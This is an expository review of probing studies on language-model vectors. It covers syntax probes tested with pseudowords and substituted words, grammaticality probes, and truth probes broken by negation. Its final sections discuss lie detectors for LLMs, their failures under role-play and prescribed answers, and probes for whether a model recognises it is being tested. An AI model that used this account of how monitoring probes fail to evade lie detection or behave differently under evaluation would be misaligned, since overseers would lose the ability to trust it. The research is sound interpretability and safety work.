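Researchers usually train and test syntactic probes on ordinary sentences, where the meanings of the words help show how they fit together. In "the soup that the guests brought spilled", anyone who knows that soup spills and that guests bring things can pair up most of the words without analysing the grammar. A probe could do the same if the vectors record which words tend to go together. Ettinger and colleagues removed such cues by generating sentences in which any noun could fill any role. Other researchers replace the words in a treebank and keep the trees. In English, replacing the words lowered probing scores by about 4 points in one study and about 15 in another.

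### Reading a tree from distances between vectors

Much of this work uses the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning designed to recover a whole dependency tree at once (*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, 2019). The probe predicts the tree distance between every two words, which is the number of links on the path between them. In "The keys to the cabinet are here", "cabinet" and "are" are adjacent, but the path between them runs through "to" and "keys", so their tree distance is 3. The tree distance between "keys" and "are" is only 1, although they are four positions apart.

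The probe consists of a single matrix B. Its predicted distance between words i and j is

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the words' vectors. Training adjusts B to bring the predicted distances as close as possible to the true ones. Squared distances suit this purpose because they can match any tree exactly, given enough dimensions, if each link has its own direction at right angles to the others. For example, if "keys" is at (0, 0), "to" at (1, 0) and "cabinet" at (1, 1), the squared distance from "keys" to "cabinet" is 2, which is the number of links between them. The ordinary distance would be 1.41.

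To turn the distances into a tree, the experimenter links the two closest words, then the next closest pair, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. The result is a minimum spanning tree.

The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of true links that this tree contains. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words with the right head, which is the word they depend on. The labelled attachment score (LAS) also requires the right relation, such as subject or object. Suppose a probe makes one mistake in the example, linking "are" to "cabinet" instead of "keys". It finds five of the six links, so its UUAS is 83%. But the path from the root now reaches the phrase through "cabinet", which reverses the direction of the links between "cabinet", "to" and "keys". Three of the seven words therefore have the wrong head, and the UAS is 57%.

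Hewitt and Manning tested the probe on the Penn Treebank. The last column of the table gives the Spearman correlation between true and predicted distances, calculated for each word and then averaged.

| Source of the tree | UUAS | Distance correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's starting word vectors | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| The same vectors passed through a random recurrent layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
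| ELMo's first contextual layer | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

Hewitt and Manning conclude that ELMo and BERT embed entire syntax trees in the geometry of their vectors. Reducing the probe's transformed space to 64 or 128 dimensions barely lowered accuracy. Researchers still use structural probes on current models. For example, *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains a 64-dimensional one on every layer.

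The distance correlation is less sensitive than UUAS to whether the probe has found the right links. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words but only 19 links, so the correlation depends mostly on pairs that are not directly linked. For these pairs, distance in the sentence predicts distance in the tree fairly well, which is why linking adjacent words scores 0.58.

### Pseudowords in real trees

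In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested probes on sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", where the "slithy toves" gyre and gimble. Readers can tell that toves are things and that gimbling is something they do, without knowing what either word means. To make such sentences, Maudslay and Cotterell added regular endings to one-syllable pseudowords, which look like English but mean nothing, producing 1,361 word forms. They then replaced words in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank with random pseudowords of the same detailed part of speech. They kept words that had no matching pseudoword, such as "the" and "of".

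They trained two probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions of the test set. They scored the first, the structural probe, by distance correlation. The second, the perceptron probe, computes distances in the same way but is trained to produce the right spanning tree instead of the right distance for every pair of words. They scored it by UUAS. The vectors came from the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

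With the perceptron probe, pseudowords lowered UUAS by an average of 15.4 points across the three models, but all three still beat every baseline. The probe on BERT scored 20.4 points higher than one that received only fixed word vectors and word positions.

The structural probe gave a less favourable result. The strongest baseline ignores the words and, for each sentence length, links the positions that are most often linked in the training data. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking adjacent words.

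These percentages make the change look larger than it is. The baseline links adjacent words whatever they are, so it scores the same on both test sets, and BERT's lead over it shrank only because BERT's correlation fell by 0.041. GPT-2 trailed the baseline by only 0.004, and beat it with the perceptron probe.

Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that syntactic probes rely partly on meaning, and that researchers should not cite them as evidence about syntax. They make no claim about what the models encode, because the probes may be at fault. A probe trained on ordinary sentences is likely to use meaning, even if the vectors also contain purely grammatical information it could use instead. To test this, researchers would have to train the probe on Jabberwocky sentences too, but Maudslay and Cotterell had too few pseudowords to do so.

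Pseudowords also remove grammatical information about individual words, along with their meaning. "Cabinet" is nearly always a noun, and a model trained on thousands of occurrences of the word can represent this. A pseudoword ending in -s could be a plural noun or a present-tense verb, and only the context shows which. Part of the drop may therefore come from losing this grammatical information, which is arguably part of syntax.

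How the models split words into pieces may have added to the drop. When a model split a word, Maudslay and Cotterell used only the vector of the first piece. A pseudoword such as "glorbs" might become "gl", "orb" and "s". BERT and RoBERTa can pass information from the ending back to the first piece, but GPT-2 processes text only from left to right, so its vector for "gl" can't reflect the "s". This may help explain why GPT-2 did worst with the structural probe, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

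### Real words and nested phrases

Replacing words with other real words avoids these problems. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps, Samih and colleagues, 2022) did this for constituency trees, which group words into nested phrases instead of linking them in pairs. For example, "the keys to the cabinet" is a noun phrase that contains the prepositional phrase "to the cabinet", which contains the noun phrase "the cabinet".

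They replaced a third or two thirds of the words in the Penn Treebank. Each new word had to occur elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same relations to its dependents. With two thirds replaced, "Mr. Vinken is chairman of Elsevier N.V., the Dutch publishing group" became "Tata Helpern s chairman plus Elsevier Ohls, a Dutch snaking group". The new sentences were not always grammatical, as the stray "s" shows.

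Unlike Maudslay and Cotterell, they also trained probes on the altered sentences. The table shows results for linear probes on RoBERTa. In the first task, the probe predicts the type of the smallest phrase containing two words from their vectors. In the second, it predicts each word's position in its phrase (beginning, middle, end or sole word) and the phrase's type. In the third, it reconstructs the whole tree, scored by F1. The last column gives the F1 for a copy of BERT with trained starting vectors and random layers.

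| Training sentences | Test sentences | Shared phrase | Place in phrase | Whole tree | Whole tree, random layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 82.8 | 91.2 | 82.6 | 51.4 |
| Two thirds replaced | Ordinary | 79.3 | 89.3 | 78.3 | 48.0 |
| Two thirds replaced | Two thirds replaced | 77.4 | 87.1 | 72.8 | 44.7 |

The middle row is the most informative because the probe was trained on largely nonsensical sentences, which gave it little opportunity to learn which meanings go together. It still reconstructed the trees of ordinary sentences with an F1 of 78.3, only 4.3 points below a probe trained on ordinary text. When both training and test sentences were altered, F1 fell by 9.8 points for RoBERTa and 6.7 points for the random layers, so RoBERTa's lead shrank only from about 31 points to 28. Most of the drop therefore also occurs without trained layers, perhaps because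 the altered sentences are harder for any probe to analyse.

Arps and colleagues report that the difference in probe accuracy between ordinary and altered data shrank as they increased the training set from 10,000 to 38,000 sentences. In an earlier version of the study, they trained the place-in-phrase probe on 10,000 sentences, and its accuracy fell by 9.2 points when they replaced two thirds of the words. In the final version, with the full training set, it fell by 4.1 points. The two versions also used different test sets, so the extra training data may not explain the whole change.

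They also ranked RoBERTa's neurons by their importance to the place-in-phrase probes. Of the top 10% for ordinary sentences, only 20.7% were also in the top 10% when two thirds of the words were new. From this, they suggest that different neurons capture syntax and meaning. However, the rankings for the two altered datasets shared 26.6% of their top neurons, which is only slightly more. The probes also reached full accuracy with a random 20% to 30% of the neurons. When so many neurons carry the same information, a probe can rely on different ones each time, so low overlap is weak evidence about what any of them represents.

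### Grammatical nonsense in five languages

*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) refined the method to produce better sentences. Its SPUD (Semantically Perturbed Universal Dependencies) treebanks cover Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. SPUD replaces only content words, such as nouns and verbs, and again requires each new word to occur elsewhere in the same syntactic context, so it replaces a verb that has an object with another verb that can take one. It then puts the new word into the right form and applies rules for each language, such as changing "an" to "a" before a consonant. For example, it turns "New training Centre is excellent" into "Extensive vacation temperature is amazing".

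Trained linguists rated some of the sentences alongside sentences from a 2018 method by Gulordava and colleagues, which matches replacement words only on part of speech and inflection.

| Language | Sentences rated | SPUD, rated grammatical | 2018 method, rated grammatical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 153 | 72.5% | 9.5% |
| English | 39 | 78.2% | 35.9% |
| French | 30 | 86.7% | 0% |

SPUD is clearly better, but the raters still judged about a fifth of its English sentences ungrammatical, compared with almost none of the originals. The samples are small, one person rated all the French ones, and the two raters for English and German agreed only moderately.

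For the probing experiment, Arps and colleagues used DepProbe, which builds directed trees with labelled relations. One linear map predicts each word's relation to its head, and another gives distances between words. DepProbe starts from the word most likely to be the root and repeatedly adds the word closest to the tree so far. As in the Jabberwocky test, the probes were trained on ordinary sentences. The table shows UAS on ordinary test sentences and the drop, in points, on SPUD sentences. mGPT is a GPT-style counterpart to the multilingual mBERT, and "Embeddings" means mBERT's starting vectors alone.

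| Language | mBERT | Drop | mGPT | Drop | Embeddings | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 63.1 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 12.6 | 43.3 | 5.8 |
| English | 74.2 | 3.8 | 58.9 | 5.5 | 45.6 | 3.5 |
| French | 76.0 | 4.4 | 69.6 | 6.2 | 48.2 | 3.0 |
| German | 84.4 | 3.4 | 84.2 | 6.8 | 49.7 | 5.5 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 3.2 | 75.6 | 5.4 | 46.6 | 3.3 |

On English, mBERT kept about 95% of its score and mGPT about 91%. LAS fell slightly more in most cases, by 4.1 points for mBERT and 6.5 for mGPT. Repeating the experiment with different random replacements and starting weights changed the scores far less than replacing the words did. Arps and colleagues conclude that the probe mostly learns syntax independently of meaning. They attribute mGPT's larger drops to the model using only the preceding words as context.

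The embedding results support the conclusion for mBERT. The embeddings' scores fell about as much as the full model's, so mBERT's lead over them changed by no more than about two points in any language. If the contextual layers had relied heavily on plausible combinations of words, that lead should have shrunk.

However, SPUD leaves many cues in place. In English, it replaced 59% of the verbs and only 38% of all words. A replacement noun in subject position must also appear as a subject elsewhere in the treebank, so words that are usually subjects tend to remain subjects. A probe can use this tendency without analysing the sentence. The test therefore shows that the probe doesn't depend much on which content words occur together, but it doesn't show that the probe can work without information about individual words.

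### Why the drops differ

| | Jabberwocky | Constituency study | SPUD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New words | Pseudowords | Real words of any class | Real content words |
| Match with the old word | Detailed part of speech | Part of speech and syntactic context | The same, plus inflection and language rules |
| Altered training sentences | No | Yes | No |
| Probe | Structural and perceptron | Linear classifiers | DepProbe |
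| Drop | 15.4 points of UUAS, average of three models | 9.8 points of F1, RoBERTa | 3.8 points of UAS, mBERT in English |

Arps and colleagues also chose SPUD's new words by part of speech and the language rules alone, without matching the syntactic context. mBERT's English UAS then fell 8.2 points from its score on ordinary sentences, to 66.0, compared with a drop of 3.8 points, to 70.4, when the context was matched. In German, the drop grew only from 3.4 to 4.7 points. Looser matching removes information about which words usually fill which role, but it also produces more ungrammatical sentences, such as "she sleeps the table", and the experiment can't separate these effects.

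Ungrammatical combinations of this kind are less of a problem in Jabberwocky sentences, because a pseudoverb has no established grammar and can appear with or without an object. However, the model has never learned anything about pseudoverbs. Arps and colleagues (2022) suggest that this unfamiliarity explains why their scores fell less than those of Maudslay and Cotterell. That is plausible, but Arps and colleagues also trained their probes on altered sentences and used about four times as much training data, which could also explain the difference.

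The choice of probe and score matters, since in Maudslay and Cotterell's results the same pseudowords caused a large drop in UUAS but a small one in distance correlation. But SPUD's use of UAS instead of UUAS probably doesn't explain its smaller drop, because UAS would normally show a larger drop than UUAS. Every missing link gives at least one word the wrong head, and sometimes several words, as in the "cabinet" example.

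None of the three studies used the same probe, model and score to compare pseudowords with real words. That comparison would be simple to run because the Jabberwocky and English SPUD sentences come from the same treebank. Training a probe on pseudowords would also show how much of the 15.4-point drop comes from what the probe learned in training.

The models' own behaviour suggests that the probe isn't the only cause. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) tests newer models on grammars whose rules follow sentence structure and on others whose rules follow only word order. The models do better with the structural rules. With pseudowords, this advantage shrinks significantly but remains across models. This experiment uses no syntactic probe, so pseudowords appear to make structure harder for the models themselves.

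Many studies still probe only ordinary sentences. *Derivational Probing* (2025), which traces how BERT builds syntax trees across its layers, acknowledges that meaning may influence its results and leaves the Jabberwocky control to future work.

### Distance, depth and interfering nouns

An average over all links can also hide mistakes on the difficult ones. In the Penn Treebank, almost half of all links join neighbouring words. A probe that found 95% of these and only 70% of the longer links would have a UUAS of about 82%, close to BERT-large's score.

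Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, separated the easy links from the hard ones. They probed BERT-large and two language models from 2023, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They used the structural probe and a Polar Probe, which also represents each link's type and direction by an angle. They trained both probes on the English Web Treebank and tested them on its test set and on 80,000 generated sentences.

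Distance between the words had the strongest effect. In sentences like "The cat quickly and silently walks", adverbs separate the subject from its verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 40 percentage points. The Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's.

Accuracy on the treebank also fell as the head of a link got deeper in the tree. At a depth of ten, the trained probes did about as well as raw, untrained distances between the model's vectors. When depth conflicted with the distance between the linked words, distance had more influence. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the probes did better on the deepest subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", which are neighbours, than on "mouse" and "moves", which are far apart.

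The most surprising failures came from short sentences with one prepositional phrase, such as "The keys to the cabinet are big". The probes often linked the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet", and most of the trees were wrong. A tree can't contain a loop, so the extra link displaced a correct one, often the link between the preposition and its noun. Results were somewhat better for BERT-large, which reads in both directions.

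The probe made more errors when the interfering noun had the same number as the subject, as in "the key to the cabinet", where either noun could take a singular verb. Ungrammatical verb forms also increased the errors. When language models predict the verb, by contrast, a nearby noun with the same number makes them assign a higher probability to the correct form, so the probe's errors don't simply mirror the model's.

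Word predictability had little effect on the probes. Diego-Simón and colleagues infer from this that probes may work better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deep links. The result fits the small drops on SPUD, but it is weak evidence about pseudowords, because an unexpected word in a web text still has a meaning and a usual part of speech.

A program drew the words of the generated sentences at random from a small vocabulary, so in "some neighbours by some boys rest", meaning does not help to show whether the neighbours or the boys are resting. In real sentences, meaning often gives a clue to the subject. The probes may have failed because of the distance between subject and verb, the missing clue, or both. Testing them on equally long sentences that contain the clue would help to separate these explanations.

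Despite these failures, the probes found far more correct links than a baseline that used only distance in the sentence. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the errors may arise because the training data contain mostly links between neighbours, because the models encode trees in a way that a linear probe distorts, or because the models represent some structures poorly. They propose training probes on sentences with more long links, which would test the first explanation. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) found that syntactic probing results for 32 models did not predict how well the models did on targeted tests of English grammar. A probe's difficulty with a construction is therefore not good evidence that the model has the same difficulty.

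Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, confirmed the effect of distance in five models, from BERT to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and calculated a separate score for each grammatical relation. On average, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. They modelled this as

accuracy = a + b ln δ

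where δ is the distance in words and b is normally negative. With the same b, going from one word to two costs as much accuracy as going from five to ten. The formula fits some relations almost perfectly, including the link between "not" and its verb, but others poorly. Frequency doesn't explain the differences between relations. Clauses such as "because I forgot them" are about as common in the treebank as passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was eaten", but the probes link them to the main verb far less accurately.

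After accounting for distance, Vigneaux and colleagues found that probes still did worse on relations with more varied head words. They measured variety with a form of entropy that counts words with similar vectors as partly the same, so a relation whose heads are "eat", "drink" and "swallow" has less variety than one whose heads are "eat", "vote" and "rust". The vectors therefore seem to encode a relation differently depending on the words it joins, which may be one reason why changing the words lowers a probe's score. None of these patterns appeared when the researchers repeated the analysis on a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words.

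## Reversing correlated properties and rewording the prompts

Experimenters can remove a cue that a probe might be using by replacing a sentence's words, or they can reverse the cue's correlation with the property being probed. For example, grammatical sentences are usually more probable than ungrammatical ones, so a probe for grammaticality may only be detecting probability. To test this, an experimenter trains the probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, then tests it on ordinary sentences. If the probe relies on probability, it will learn to associate low probability with grammaticality and should score below chance on the test.

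### The difference-of-means probe

Several of these experiments use a probe that needs almost no training. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call it a mass-mean probe. The experimenter averages the vectors for each label and subtracts one average from the other:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

The experimenter first subtracts the overall average from every vector. The probe then labels a vector h as 1 if θ·h is positive and 0 if it is negative. Marks and Tegmark point out that logistic regression can miss a property's direction, because the direction it learns tilts to avoid interference from a second, overlapping feature.

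A difference-of-means probe can't exclude a confound, because any difference between the two averages becomes part of θ. Suppose each vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for a grammatical sentence and −1 for an ungrammatical one, and the second measures probability. In ordinary data, the second number averages 0.5 for grammatical sentences and −0.5 for ungrammatical ones. In the reversed training data, it averages −2 for grammatical sentences and 2 for ungrammatical ones. The last two columns show the probe's output for an average grammatical test sentence, which should be positive.

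| What the vectors encode | θ, ordinary training | θ, reversed training | Output, ordinary | Output, reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammaticality only | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Probability only | (0, 1) | (0, −4) | 0.5 | −2 |
| Both | (2, 1) | (2, −4) | 2.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the probe fails even though the vectors encode grammaticality perfectly, so a large drop doesn't show that the property is missing. A small drop is more informative, because it means probability has little influence on this probe. A small drop would mean less with logistic regression, which can give the second number little weight whenever the first already separates the training sentences.

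### Grammaticality in 25 models

In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) ran this test on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probes read the last layer's vector for the sentence's final punctuation mark. Much of their data comes from BLiMP, a collection of 67 datasets of paired English sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump".

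Each probe normally learned from 1,600 sentences. Li and Kim counted a probe as successful on a dataset if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of probes trained on shuffled labels, and by at least five percentage points. This threshold is low enough that a probe with 56% accuracy could pass. In the five models with the strongest results, successful probes averaged 66.6% accuracy on English.

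They first trained probes on example sentences from linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, then tested them on all 67 BLiMP datasets. The probes succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets for the smallest Pythia model and on 94.0% for Qwen3 14B. Next, they trained a probe on each of 40 BLiMP datasets and tested each probe on all 40. When they left out tests on the same grammatical phenomenon as the training data, the success rate fell by only 2.2 points on average. For instance, a probe trained on subject–verb agreement could often detect quite different kinds of errors.

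However, accuracy averaged 6.6 points lower when training and test data covered different phenomena than when they covered the same one. Accuracy was also higher when the datasets had similar sentence lengths or shared words, but the probes still beat the shuffled-label probes after Li and Kim removed these effects statistically.

As a control, they probed the sentences partway through. Probes succeeded in every model at the word where the error appears, such as "likes", but found nothing beyond noise one word earlier. This control is weaker than it sounds, because both sentences in the example read "These dogs" before the verb. A model that reads from left to right gives them identical vectors there, so no probe could tell them apart. Only pairs whose earlier words differ can test whether the probes use some other cue.

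To reverse the correlation, Li and Kim drew the grammatical training sentences from the least probable fifth and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. Across the 25 models, the change in average accuracy ranged from −3.19 to +6.12 points. When they instead strengthened the usual correlation between grammaticality and probability, the change ranged from −2.61 to +1.53 points. Accuracy can therefore change by two or three points whether the correlation is reversed or strengthened. Except in the smallest models, nearly every probe that had succeeded with ordinary training also succeeded with reversed training.

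The largest drop, 3.19 points, looks less negligible compared with the probes' accuracy. If that model's probes normally scored about 66%, the drop would be a fifth of their lead over the 50% expected from guessing. But a probe that relied mainly on probability would have fallen below 50%.

The experiment reverses the correlation between grammaticality and the probability of the whole sentence, which depends heavily on the sentence's length and how common its words are. A short ungrammatical sentence made of common words can be highly probable yet less probable than its corrected version. A probe that detects words that are unlikely given the preceding words could therefore still work after the reversal. Reversing that cue would require grammatical sentences that contain a surprising word and ungrammatical sentences that don't, which are harder to find.

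### Plausibility and acceptability

People also find sentences odd for reasons other than grammar. Li and Kim therefore tested their probes on 26 datasets about other properties, including whether an event is plausible, whether a statement is true and how easily a reader can picture the scene. Grammaticality probes succeeded on 55.9% of grammaticality tests and 11.2% of tests of other properties. Probes trained on the other properties succeeded on 11.5% of grammaticality tests.

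The gap suggests that the probes detect something fairly specific. Its size is harder to interpret without knowing how well a probe can detect each of the other properties when trained on it. If the last layer barely encodes how exciting a sentence is, for example, a grammaticality probe would probably have a low success rate on that property whatever it had learned.

A second test used sentences that make no sense whether or not they are grammatical, such as one in which an idea eats a chair. Li and Kim reasoned that a probe for general oddness would treat them all as bad and fail to separate the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones. Probes trained on plausible sentences lost only 1.06 points on average, and 90.2% of those that had succeeded on plausible sentences also succeeded on the implausible counterparts. However, an oddness probe could still separate the implausible sentences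 if a grammatical error makes them even odder.

The third test removes the other properties from the probe itself. If φ is the difference-of-means direction for another property, the adjusted probe is

θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

Li and Kim kept only the part of the probe direction θ at right angles to φ, where φ was either the average direction of all the other properties or the single direction most similar to θ. Neither change affected accuracy much, except in some smaller models. When they instead removed the average direction of 26 other grammaticality probes, accuracy dropped to chance. This control shows that the method can destroy a probe and that probes trained on different errors share much of their direction. However, subtracting one direction can't remove a property that the vectors encode along several. Li and Kim conclude that their probes detect a mixture of grammaticality and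 general acceptability in which grammaticality dominates.

They also tested English-trained probes on five other languages, using the five strongest models. Compared with probes trained on the language being tested, performance dropped little for the Llama models but a great deal for OLMo 7B and Qwen3 4B.

Li and Kim list several limits. They didn't search for the best layer in each model, they still couldn't detect some kinds of error, and they haven't connected the grammaticality direction to any representation of syntactic structure. The models' training text may also include discussions of grammar, perhaps even the BLiMP paper. Li and Kim plan to repeat the experiments with nonce words.

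### Truth and the word "not"

Negating statements reverses the correlation between their truth and their probability, with no special sampling. A model assigns a high probability to "France" after both "The city of Paris is in" and "The city of Paris is not in", but only the first resulting statement is true. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2 70B assigns to it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about the locations of cities and −0.63 for their negations. For statements about Spanish vocabulary and their negations, it was 0.95 and −0.89.

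In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used negation to test a published truth probe. They rebuilt it for LLaMA 30B as an MLP trained on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements. The table shows its accuracy, in percent, on statements about science and companies. In the "No negation" condition, the training data contained only affirmative statements, none of them about the topic under test. In the "Some negation" condition, it also included affirmative statements about that topic and negated statements about the other of the two.

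| Layer (of 60) | Science | Negated science, no negation | Negated science, some negation | Companies | Negated companies, no negation | Negated companies, some negation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |

When probes are trained without negated statements, five of the six scores on negated statements are below 50%, as one would expect from a probe that relies on a reversed cue. A probe that ignored "not" entirely would have done even worse, scoring about 18% at layer 56, because it would get a negated statement right only when it got the original wrong.

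Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probe had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it. They list many candidates, including "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". More varied data can rule out the first, but the second is harder to rule out because researchers can label only statements whose truth they know.

They also tested a method that needs no truth labels. Contrast-Consistent Search trains a probe on pairs made of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives them probabilities p and q of being true, training minimizes

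(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is near zero. A probe that detects truth meets both conditions, but so does one that outputs 0.99 for every statement without "not" and 0.01 for every statement with it. In two of the three layers, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did almost exactly this, with average outputs of 0.97 to 0.99 for affirmative statements and 0.01 to 0.04 for negated ones. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The method normalizes the two groups of vectors separately to hide which contains the negations, but this didn't work on their data.

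### Training on both polarities

Marks and Tegmark added negated statements to the training data for simpler probes on LLaMA-2 models. Training on statements about cities together with their negations improved transfer to other topics, mainly because the probes did better on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. Training on "x is larger than y" together with "x is smaller than y" also helped. In the two larger models, probes trained on these number comparisons correctly classified over 95% of the affirmative statements about Spanish vocabulary.

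Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on probability and tested them on truth. The training texts made no factual claims and ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on Spanish vocabulary, where truth and probability go together, but did worse than chance on datasets where the two conflict. A truth probe that works on both kinds of data must be using more than probability. They acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from what people commonly believe.

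Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain why negation matters so much. They approximate the vector of a statement as

h = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while t_P reverses under negation. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements finds a direction proportional to t_G + t_P. For a true negated statement, with the topic average removed, its output is proportional to

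(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the output is negative and the probe labels true negated statements as false. This would produce below-chance accuracy even though the vectors encode truth along t_G.

The formula may also explain why adding some negation helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. If a share q of the training statements are negated, and the affirmative and negated statements are each half true and half false, the probe's direction is proportional to t_G + (1 − 2q)t_P. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated company statements to about 16,000 affirmative ones, so q was about 3% and the weight on t_P would fall only from 1 to 0.93. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, as in the later studies, the weight falls to zero. Their probe was an MLP, so the formula is only a rough guide to how it behaved.

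Using Llama 3 8B, Bürger and colleagues trained on all but one topic and tested on the one left out. The direction t_G gave high accuracy on both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P did well on affirmative statements but was almost always wrong on negated ones. Their full method detected simple false statements with 94% accuracy and lies that models told in realistic scenarios with 95%.

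Statements vary in more ways than negation. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained truth probes on more than 40 datasets and found that using more varied datasets improved transfer more than adding examples did. This fits the formula, since more affirmative statements of the same kind would leave the weight on t_P unchanged.

### Typos, translations and prescribed answers

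Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, asked whether the problem lies in the trained probe or in the vectors. Most studies train a probe on one kind of text and test it on another. Haller and colleagues instead altered both the training and the test statements, so that the probe could learn a direction that suited the new wording. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order (as in "Much to learn, you still have"), negated the statements, or translated them into French and Spanish.

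On simple statements in their original wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. Typos, changes in punctuation and unusual word order lowered the AUC, and the drop was larger when they made the text less probable. Translation also lowered it, even though the translated text was no less probable under the model. Negation had no effect on an MLP probe, and Haller and colleagues infer that the 2023 failure on negation came from the trained probe, not the vectors. This is consistent with the two-direction account, in which a probe trained and tested on negated statements can use t_G − t_P, a direction that would work badly on affirmative ones.

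Haller and colleagues conclude that models' representations of truth depend on a superficial resemblance to the training text. The typo results may have a simpler explanation, since a model can't check a claim about a city whose name it no longer recognizes. When they asked Llama directly whether the statements were true, its answers got worse even faster than the probes did. They found a similar decline for questions that the models answer correctly, but they chose those questions using the answers to the original wording. They also acknowledge that some of the alterations are unnatural, and that it is difficult to automate natural paraphrases that keep the same meaning.

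The true answer can also coincide with the answer a model has been told to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that if a probe is trained only on cases where the model complies with its instructions, no amount of similar data can separate the two, and validation on the same kind of data can't reveal the problem. A probe trained on mixed contexts recovered the truth from the final layer with an AUC of 1.000. However, its training data were more plentiful as well as more varied, and the paper leaves a comparison with equal amounts to future work. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that lie detectors also fail in role-play.

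Some changes to a prompt's wording have little effect on a probe's median accuracy. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a lie detector that asks the model "Did you lie in the last message" and probes the model's vector at the yes-or-no answer. Its median balanced accuracy, which gives lies and honest answers equal weight, was 0.82. Probes trained with two other questions, about whether the model had been honest or truthful, both scored 0.79. The best question varied by model. The alternatives did better on Qwen 3.5 4B and worse on DeepSeek-V3.2, so a comparison between two models could depend on the question.

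### Thirty-six prompt pairs around the same text

That dependence is much stronger in probes for whether a model is being tested. Researchers want to detect this because a model might behave differently when it recognizes a test. They usually subtract the average vector for prompts that describe normal use from the average for prompts that announce an evaluation, then apply this difference-of-means probe to a separate set of texts.

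Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, varied only the wording of these prompts. Noël wrote six announcements of an evaluation and six descriptions of normal use, combined them into 36 pairs, and wrapped identical task text in each. The test set contained 400 prompts labelled as testing or normal use. A model's score is its largest |AUC − 0.5| across layers, so 0 is chance and 0.5 is perfect.

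The table shows three pairs on four sizes of Qwen2.5. In all three, the evaluation prompt describes a trial that human supervisors are monitoring. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Description of normal use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
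| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude from the first pair alone that larger models are better at recognizing tests, and from the third alone that they are worse. Over all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. Two earlier studies had reported opposite trends, and Noël argues that the choice of prompt can explain the disagreement.

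A correlation based on four models could easily be noise. To check this, Noël split the test prompts in half and calculated the trend for each pair of prompts on both halves. The two sets correlated at 0.78, or an estimated 0.87 for the full test set. The trends are therefore largely repeatable for a given pair of prompts, even though they differ between pairs.

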